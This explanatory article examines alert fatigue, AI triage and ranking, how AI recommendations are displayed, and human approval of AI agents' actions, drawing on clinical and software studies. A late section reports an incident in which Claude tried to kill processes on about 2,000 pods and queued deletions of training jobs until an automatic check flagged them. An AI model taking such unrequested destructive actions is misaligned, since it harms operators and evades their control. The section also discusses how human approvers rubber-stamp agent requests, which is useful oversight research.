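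The alerts also came late. On average, the model raised an alert 1.4 minutes into the call. Dispatchers who saw it recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds later, compared with 22 seconds when the system suppressed the alert.

About 82% of alerts were false alarms, and most of the correct ones were for arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. If dispatchers had followed every alert, including the suppressed ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses. When a dispatcher had listened to a call and not judged it to be a cardiac arrest, an alert was therefore right only about once in 29 times, so dispatchers who stuck to their own judgement were usually correct.

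The dispatchers may still have been wrong to ignore alerts. Following every alert is the better policy if missing a cardiac arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as sending a needless full response. Many people would accept that ratio when a life is at stake, particularly as following every alert would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. In 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest.

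The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes, so a dispatcher could not tell which of the caller's words had triggered an alert. Blomberg and colleagues blame low compliance and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also want a more specific model. The trial can't show which change would help most, because every dispatcher had the same tool and instructions.

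The trial also can't show how the absence of an alert affects dispatchers. Its main comparison left out the arrests that the model failed to flag, about 165 of 1,110. Dispatchers also had little reason to be reassured when no alert appeared, since the system suppressed about half of its alerts and was down for a quarter of calls.

### Is it fatigue?

The most common evidence for alert fatigue is the override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss without following the recommendation. The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which has not yet been peer reviewed, combined studies of warnings that two medicines may interact. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these warnings, with rates from 55% to 96% in individual studies.

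Some overrides are good decisions. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90% between studies, so the override rate is a poor measure of how much harm overrides do. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The two most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. If these reasons were sincere, the physicians were following the advice even though they dismissed the alert. But they may have picked whichever reason let them get on with their work.

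*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looked at 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined a measure of alert fatigue. It recommends looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. If half of the technician's alerts are false and he dismisses half of them every month, he may be judging them well. But if he acts on 95% of the real ones in January and 70% in June, something has gone wrong. Detecting that decline requires someone to check which alerts were real.

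*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two possible reasons people ignore alerts. One is overload, in which people receive too many alerts to tell the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to the same alert as it becomes familiar. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians typically accepted about one reminder in five.

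The results fit overload better than desensitisation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, whereas desensitisation would have caused a decline.

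If the 30% drop is a causal effect, sending more reminders can reduce the number a clinician accepts. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With four reminders she accepts 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49. This is another reason to doubt the earlier cost table, which counted every false alarm at the same $5. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

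Timing may also explain some of the dismissals, since these reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician described opening a chart for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something that could wait. Staff in some hospitals have switched off alarms from wearable monitors, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*.

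People don't always tire of alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. These alerts were rare and concerned a known fact about the patient. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so the same alert can suit one kind of work much better than another.

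### A sepsis alert and its successor

Repetition also makes precision look higher on paper than it is on a ward. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Independent evaluations of that first version gave an area under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models in general performed worse and varied more in practice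 than the company's figures suggested.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14%.

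Those figures count each visit once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision was 2% to 4%. Staff who responded to every score would evaluate 24 to 69 scores for each correct one. The team therefore recommends silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after an alert.

The new model has an advantage over the Copenhagen alerts because its warnings can come early enough to give staff new information, provided that they still read them. When the model was right, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues evaluated the predictions but not how staff responded to them. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health organisations were still using the first.

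### What people miss when nothing is marked

A message that gets no alert can cause harm if the technician reads it less carefully or not at all. People can compensate for missed alerts. The students with the miss-prone alarm knew that it missed most faults, and they caught 95% of the ones it missed, but their tracking suffered. The technician has to find 2 urgent messages among 933, and skimming them all takes more than two and a half hours, even at ten seconds each.

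People usually compensate less well than those students did. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still caught fewer than people doing the job by hand. Complacency is also more likely with highly reliable systems. A better assistant leaves fewer urgent messages unmarked, but the technician is therefore less likely to find each one. He may still miss fewer overall. If he finds half of 6 unmarked messages, he misses 3, but if he finds none of 2, he misses only 2.

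An explicit "normal" or "low" mark could lead people to check a message even less, because it looks like a judgement that the message is safe. A message can also have no alert because the system never assessed it, as with the very short emails that Outlook's Copilot skips.

### How ranking makes unmarked messages wait

Messages not marked urgent are read later, even by someone who reads every message with equal care. Much of the evidence comes from radiology departments. Many still read scans in the order they arrive, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, and doctors' own urgency labels, such as "ASAP", are often ambiguous. AI software can instead move scans with suspected urgent findings to the front of the queue.

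The gains for those scans can be large. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites one deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found significantly shorter delays for outpatients and inpatients, but not for emergency scans, which radiologists presumably read quickly anyway.

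Average turnaround can improve while the cases that the software misses wait longer. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* describes a system that cut turnaround time for abnormal chest X-rays by 44%. Its sensitivity was 79%, so it left about one abnormal X-ray in five unflagged. Some scans may not get a rank. The flow chart in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) has a separate category for X-rays taken from non-standard angles, which the software failed to process. In daily use, someone has to decide where such scans go in the queue.

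Reordering a queue creates no extra reading time, so every minute taken off one message's wait is added to the wait for others. Suppose a power cut sends 40 messages to the maintenance inbox almost at once, 5 of them urgent, and the technician needs three minutes for each. The assistant marks 10 messages, including 4 of the urgent ones, and the technician reads those 10 first.

| Messages | Average wait in arrival order | Average wait with marked messages first |
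|---|---|---|
| 4 urgent, marked | 58.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 6 ordinary, marked | 58.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 1 urgent, unmarked | 58.5 minutes | 73.5 minutes |
| 29 ordinary, unmarked | 58.5 minutes | 73.5 minutes |
| All 40 | 58.5 minutes | 58.5 minutes |

The urgent message that the assistant missed waits 15 minutes longer on average, even though the technician reads every message and doesn't particularly trust the assistant. If the assistant sorts the whole list by score and puts that message last, it waits 117 minutes.

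### When prioritising still helps

A supporter of ranking could reply that this trade-off is worthwhile, and in the example it is. Ranking cuts the five urgent messages' total wait from 292.5 minutes to 127.5, or to 171 if the missed message comes last.

The same calculation works for any batch that someone reads to the end. Call the share of messages that the system marks f and its sensitivity s. Marked messages wait on average f ÷ 2 of the time needed to clear the queue, and unmarked ones wait (1 + f) ÷ 2. The average for urgent messages is therefore:

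s × f ÷ 2 + (1 − s) × (1 + f) ÷ 2 = (1 + f − s) ÷ 2

When messages are read in arrival order, the average wait is one half. Ranking therefore shortens the average wait for urgent messages whenever s is greater than f, meaning that the system marks a larger share of urgent messages than of all messages.

That standard is much easier to meet than the ones for leaving messages unread. In the Medicaid test, GPT-5.5 caught 32% of hazards but marked only 15% of messages. In a queue that takes ten hours to clear, staff who read the marked messages first would reach hazards about 51 minutes sooner on average than in arrival order. The word-frequency classifier caught 97% of hazards but marked 91% of messages, so staff would reach hazards only about 17 minutes sooner. The few hazards it missed would wait nearly twice as long as in arrival order.

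Ranking messages by urgency is less worthwhile if the urgent messages it misses are the most serious. In the power-cut example, ranking saves the four marked urgent messages a total of 180 minutes and delays the unmarked one by 15. Arrival order would be better if each minute of delay to the unmarked message did more than 12 times as much harm as a minute's delay to one of the others. This is a real possibility, because systems don't miss cases at random. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but missed many severe asthma attacks.

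Arrival order is also a weak baseline. If the clerk who sorts the inbox already recognises most urgent messages, the assistant has to do better than the clerk, and the formula overstates how much the assistant adds.

The biggest problem is that work keeps arriving. Suppose the technician can read 20 messages an hour and the assistant marks 12 new ones every hour. An unmarked message with 30 others ahead of it would wait an hour and a half if he read them in arrival order. If he reads marked messages first, he has time for only 8 unmarked ones an hour, and the same message waits three and three-quarter hours. If the assistant marked 20 an hour, he would never reach it. A scan would also go unread if a hospital let its software take it off the list, a possibility that *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* mentions.

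The claim that every message eventually gets read is therefore useful only if the wait has a limit. A team can set one by moving any message to the front of the queue once it has waited, say, two hours. Messages marked urgent will then wait a little longer. If old messages keep moving to the front all day, the team has more mail than it can read in time, however the messages are ranked.

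## How should an urgent recommendation be shown so that a person can judge it?

When the technician receives the alert about pump 3, he has to decide whether the assistant is right, and the screen's layout affects how easily he can tell. Designers disagree about whether the assistant should advise him to shut the pump down or only gather the facts and leave the conclusion to him.

### Recommend, or only inform?

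A recommendation is quick to read and hard to misunderstand. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, surveyed 19 physicians about software to help treat badly injured children, and 17 wanted it to recommend treatments. In a separate interview, a physician complained that a label such as "medium risk" would not make clear whether the treatment was recommended.

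Supporters of the other approach want the system to organise the evidence so that people can test their own ideas against it. They expect this to reduce over-reliance and leave more authority with the person. Authority matters to doctors partly for legal reasons. Some of those interviewed worried about having to defend overruling a recommendation kept in the hospital's records.

Mastrianni and colleagues then compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma-care providers from six American health systems. Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real patients, deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. Participants heard the findings over about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish. In three cases, they had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as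 participants heard them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision once the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Showing information and recommendations together raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.8 compared with no support, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.7. Information alone raised the odds by a factor of 1.26, but the range (0.79 to 1.98) includes no effect. The two displays did not differ significantly either (p = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations is better than giving information alone. Information alone had half as many cases as the combined display, which made a real benefit harder to detect. Neither display made people slower.

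The accuracy figures depend on when people settled on their final answer:

| Support | Final answer during the report | Final answer after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The 64% is puzzling because both displays looked the same at that point, before the recommendations appeared. It may be partly because people who later changed a wrong answer moved into the right-hand column, and chance may also have contributed. Either way, the recommendations probably account for only part of the combined display's advantage.

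Changed answers are a more direct measure of the recommendations' effect. Participants saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of them. They saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched from right to wrong in 2. In another 134 decisions, they moved to the next case before any recommendation appeared.

Of the 71 decisions made with a wrong recommendation on screen, 36 were correct, 34 were incorrect and one ran out of time. In 26 of the 34, the participant had already chosen the wrong answer that the AI went on to recommend. The AI was not the source of those answers, though its agreement may have discouraged participants from reconsidering them. These experts held on to their own views much more firmly than the participants in Johnson's bone-disease experiment, and they kept 51 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation.

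Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a recommendation that differed from their own view even when it was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting". A surgical resident expected that in a real emergency, not knowing how accurate the AI was, they would be more afraid of going against it.

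The information display showed which findings were normal but left out tests that nobody had done yet, so it could look reassuring only because it was incomplete. Few participants worried about the display, and one called it "pretty objective", so they may have trusted it too much.

### Asking for a first judgment

Most participants in the trauma experiment had formed a view before the recommendation arrived, because it came last. A designer can also require people to form a view first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed this idea from medicine, where cognitive forcing measures such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression.

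In an online study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient they thought was highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to either give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

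When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of answers under the ordinary designs and 48% under the three forcing designs combined. The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%. People got 49% right on the same meals with no AI, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that asking for a first judgment works better than a simple delay.

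Forcing did not improve results overall. Across all meals, people identified the right ingredient 56% of the time under the ordinary designs and 57% under the forcing ones. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell by about five points when the AI was right. People also tended to prefer and trust the designs under which they were worst at catching the AI's errors. An employer who asks staff which screen they like could therefore choose one that makes those errors harder to catch.

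The effect does not appear in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the full task of choosing both ingredients.

A first judgment also takes time. In the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and their over-reliance was 15 percentage points lower. Suppose the technician needs 15 seconds for a first judgment and over-reliance falls by the same amount. If one shutdown recommendation in ten is wrong and a needless shutdown costs $30,000, the first judgment saves 0.1 × 0.15 × $30,000, or $450 per alert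 on average. If a real alert means the pump is taking $200 of damage a minute, the delay costs 0.9 × 0.25 × $200, or $45 per alert on average.

He may also reject more correct recommendations. If he rejects an additional 5% of them, and each rejection means ten more minutes of damage, that adds $90. The total cost of $135 is still well below $450. The first judgment costs more than it saves when damage exceeds about $670 a minute. Above that rate, the assistant should show its recommendation immediately or take a holding action (a reversible step that limits harm while a person decides).

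The trauma experiment suggests a way to keep the delay from wasting much time. Participants formed their first view while the findings were still coming in. An assistant could likewise show the technician the message about pump 3 at once and ask for his view while it retrieves temperature records. But if he has seen only the word "urgent", his first judgment will be a guess, and he may stick to it.

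### Explanations that persuade

Many assistants add a few sentences of reasoning to a recommendation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps. They gave 320 people facts about a student or a worker and asked them to predict whether the student had passed a class or the worker earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

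The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03). The increase was marginal with mildly persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people disliked the exaggerated language.

Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People without explanations were better at telling the two apart. When people saw explanations, their acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of correct ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. People also took longer to answer after an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. Someone dealing with an urgent alert would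 also lose the reading time.

Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. If a system warns that pump 3 is probably overheating, a technician can compare the temperature with its safe limit in a second and confirm the reading on the gauge, whereas a paragraph explaining the warning is hard to check.

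### Grading the alert

A single "urgent" label can combine how serious the problem would be, how likely it is to be real, and how soon someone must act. Some systems grade alerts by one of these.

Drug warnings are often graded by seriousness. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for dangerous combinations of medicines. Only one hospital showed the warnings in tiers. Clinicians there accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

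The gap is large, but the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. The rate of exactly 100% may also mean that the software didn't let clinicians override the most severe warnings. If so, we can't learn much from the figure about whether tiers help people judge.

A severe label doesn't guarantee attention. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the system classed as "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, so most were probably reasonable. Almost half of the warnings concerned a single pairing of blood thinners. The hospital's problem was that so many of its most severe warnings did not fit the patient.

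Other systems grade alerts by likelihood. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested these on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while an automatic check inspected 100 containers. When it raised an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no way to inspect it. Each version of the system raised 68 alerts:

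| System | Alert level | Share that were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Weaker warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts acted on every alarm and ignored most of the weaker warnings. They made fewer wrong decisions than students with the plain alarm, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. Students with three alert levels made the fewest wrong decisions. Since the students could not tell real alerts from false ones, their response rates imply about 22 needless repairs with the plain alarm and about 10 with two levels.

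Grading the warnings did not significantly reduce the number of faults that students missed. By the same calculation, they would have ignored about 13 real faults with the plain alarm and 12 with two levels. With two levels, the missed faults were among the warnings that students felt free to ignore.

That was sensible in the game, where a missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points. In the maintenance inbox, a miss is 40 times as bad as a needless interruption, so a warning with a 29% chance of being real is well worth checking. A technician who treats it as the students did would make a serious mistake. The lower grade should come with an easy response, such as "check on your next round", because people may read a low percentage as permission to do nothing.

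More alert levels do not always help. Student pilots watching for air traffic conflicts did no better with three levels than with two, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that their students treated the weakest warning in a three-level system as no alert, in effect reducing the system to two levels.

### Two versions of the pump 3 alert

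The table shows two ways to present the same alert at 14:04. The details are invented, but the costs come from the earlier example.

| Part of the screen | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | URGENT: pump 3 is about to fail | Pump 3 may be overheating |
| Original message | Replaced by a summary | "Pump 3 feels hot, can someone look?" (operator, 14:02) |
| Reading | "Critically high temperature" | Bearing at 96 °C, limit 85 °C, measured at 13:58 (6 minutes ago) |
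| Likelihood | None | 45 of the last 50 alerts like this were real |
| Deadline | "Act now" | Decide by 14:25 (the assistant's estimate from the rising temperature; the message gives no deadline) |
| Unknown | None | No second sensor has confirmed the reading; the furnace may need pump 3 for cooling |
| Cost of waiting | "Every second counts" | About $200 a minute if the pump is overheating; a needless shutdown costs about $30,000; the pump is 10 minutes away |
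| Choices | A large "Shut down" button and a small "Dismiss" link | "Shut down", "Keep running" and "Not sure: check or ask", all the same size and one tap each |
| Recommendation | First, in red | After the technician's first choice, if it differs |

The original message and the reading give him something to check. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey report in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* that information for validating alarms helps counter the tendency to ignore them. Showing the original wording also means he doesn't have to rely on a summary, which he may accept because it is fluent, even if it is wrong. Showing the age of the reading is a design judgment. A pump may have cooled or become much hotter in the six minutes since its temperature was taken.

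The likelihood line follows the graded-alarm experiments, but it uses a count because a count also shows how many past alerts the rate is based on. If 45 of 50 alerts were real, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The line is useful only if someone records how each alert turned out.

Stating where the deadline comes from is also a design judgment. It should help the technician tell a measured trend from the sender's demand for speed, which matters most when the message might be fraudulent.

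The lines on what is unknown and what waiting costs are adapted from proposals by Mastrianni and colleagues. They suggest displaying what information is missing, how long it would take to obtain, how likely it is to change the recommendation and how the patient might change in the meantime. Nobody in their experiment saw such a display, so its benefits are unproven. In this example, though, the figures affect the decision because they show that checking the pump before shutting it down is cheaper on average. The poor version would have hurried the technician into shutting it down without checking.

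"Not sure" gets its own button because people may not volunteer their doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice made people less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A button might restore that willingness, but this is untested. Making all three choices equally easy is also a design judgment, but it fits Mastrianni and colleagues' concern that any extra burden on disagreement takes authority away from the person who remains responsible. If refusing requires a written reason and accepting doesn't, a busy technician has a motive to accept.

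The recommendation comes last because of the evidence on first judgments. If the technician's first choice matches the recommendation, he needs no second step. If it differs, the screen shows the recommendation and he can keep or change his answer. Skipping the second step when they match saves time but gives up a chance to catch cases in which he and the assistant make the same mistake, as happened in 26 of the trauma decisions.

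The better version also takes longer to read. An extra 30 seconds costs $90 on average at these rates, and the physicians Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed wanted a clean, concise display. A team could shorten it by putting the message, the reading, the main unknown and the three buttons on the first screen, with the rest one tap away. The team should then time its own technicians on both versions, using some alerts that are wrong, before deciding what to leave out.

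## Who should get the alert, and what should happen if nobody answers?

A clear screen doesn't help if the technician has left his phone in his locker. Someone has to decide beforehand who gets the alert about pump 3, how long that person has to answer, and what the assistant may do if they don't.

### What silence means

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in their 2000 paper on human interaction with automation, set out ten levels of automation, building on a scale that Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action and the person carries it out. At level 10, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Three levels in between matter most for an urgent recommendation:

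| Level | What the system does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (consent) | Acts only if a person approves | The pump keeps running |
| 6 (veto) | Gives a person limited time to object, then acts | The pump stops when the time runs out |
| 7 (automation with notice) | Acts, then tells the person | The pump has already stopped |

Above level 7, the system reports what it did only if people ask, or only if it decides to, so the next shift might not know why the pump had stopped.

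If the technician answers within a minute, requiring his consent and giving him a veto lead to much the same result. They differ when he doesn't answer, so choosing between them mostly means deciding whether the system should act without a reply.

Requiring a person's approval makes sense for actions that are hard to undo and for cases where the person probably knows something the system doesn't, such as that pump 3 cools a furnace. But waiting for approval can cause harm. If the pump seizes while a correct proposal sits unread, the approval rule has contributed to the failure.

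A veto limits that delay, and it works well if the recommendations are usually right and the person has a real chance to object. But a technician who says nothing may agree, be busy or never have seen the alert. If he needs ten minutes to walk to the pump and check it, a two-minute veto window makes the system automatic in practice.

Full automation makes sense when harm would occur before anyone could respond, or when a wrong action would do little harm. Because nobody reviews each case, people have to examine the rule carefully before they switch it on.

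The earlier threshold for acting without approval also helps determine when silence should count as permission. The same assistant might need consent to stop the pump but be allowed to slow it down if nobody objects. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* makes a similar point about invoices. An agent could settle small discrepancies itself and send unusual cases to a person, while a change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check outside the agent's control. A single "autonomous" or "human approved" setting for the whole job couldn't reflect these differences.

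### What approval rates can't show

Consent protects the pump only if the person considers each request. The most detailed recent figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its requests to take a single step but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

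Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, which is plausible, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful reviewer might reject those 10 and another 20 that she finds clumsy. A careless one might reject 30 clumsy requests and approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro that if people approve 99% of proposals, "you probably have a rubber stamp". A rate that high is a good reason to look more closely, but an excellent agent with an attentive reviewer would produce it too.

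The high rejection rate for plans may mean that people read plans more carefully, or just that they have more opinions about how to approach a job than about whether to run one command.

Anthropic also tested a better measure, the share of bad requests that people catch. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

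Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

The setting was artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Those who encountered the dangerous command after 50 requests may also have differed from those who encountered it early, for example by working faster. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, since it was about to make the automatic check the default for many customers. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a much more careful group could still miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

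A blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), describes a separate study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. With continued use, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and reviewers' comments fell by 22%. The post is a second-hand account, and better code could also explain the trend.

Some experienced users may have switched from approving an AI agent's actions to monitoring it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are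 thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the rise in interruptions less weight, noting that these users "don't intervene much more often".

Users don't always interrupt an agent because they caught a mistake. In Anthropic's breakdown, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The data also don't show how many mistakes passed without an interruption. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release, but the technician can't test a shutdown before it affects the furnace.

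The same study looked at what agents built by other companies on Anthropic's models were doing. One group of tasks, monitoring email and alerting operators to urgent business messages, scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk on ten-point scales. The low risk score is only partly reassuring, because a model assigned it by looking at single actions, so an urgent email that never led to an alert might not affect the score.

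An agent can also do serious damage in a single step that nobody asked for. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. The only account is a short one from Anthropic, which sells both the agent and the check. The incident still shows why an approval rule has to block the action itself, since an instruction to ask first would not have helped if the agent failed to ask.

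### Nurses who screen the alerts

Another way to protect a busy person's attention is to have someone else review the alerts first. Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare organisation, did this with the Advance Alert Monitor, which warns that a patient on an ordinary hospital ward may soon deteriorate. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examines its introduction at 19 hospitals in Northern California.

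Every hour, a statistical model estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. At that threshold, it catches about half of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

In an earlier pilot at two other hospitals, ward staff could see the model's scores on their own screens. For the wider rollout, Kaiser removed the scores from those screens and put a remote nurse between the model and the ward, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020). The remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and speaks to the physician, who decides on treatment. The remote nurse then checks that the hospital followed the procedure.

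Someone always has to be free to respond. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from AHRQ, the American government's healthcare research agency, reports that Kaiser dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses to rapid response at each hospital, enough to fill one post around the clock if each works 40 hours a week. These nurses have no regular patients. They must assess the patient, act and document it within three hours of the alert, and AHRQ reports that they have consistently done so more than 90% of the time.

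Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to this response with 28,462 in which a patient reached the same threshold before the programme was running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the first group had died, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 16% lower in the first group, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%. Patients who never reached the threshold did not die more often with the programme running, so the extra attention given to others apparently did not endanger them.

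The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the remote nurses saved lives. The study did not randomise individual patients, and the hospitals started the programme at different times. The programme introduced the model, the remote nurses, dedicated rapid-response nurses, standard procedures and easier access to palliative care together. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring that could explain the fall in deaths, and they can't rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. No hospital in their main analysis used the model without the remote nurses.

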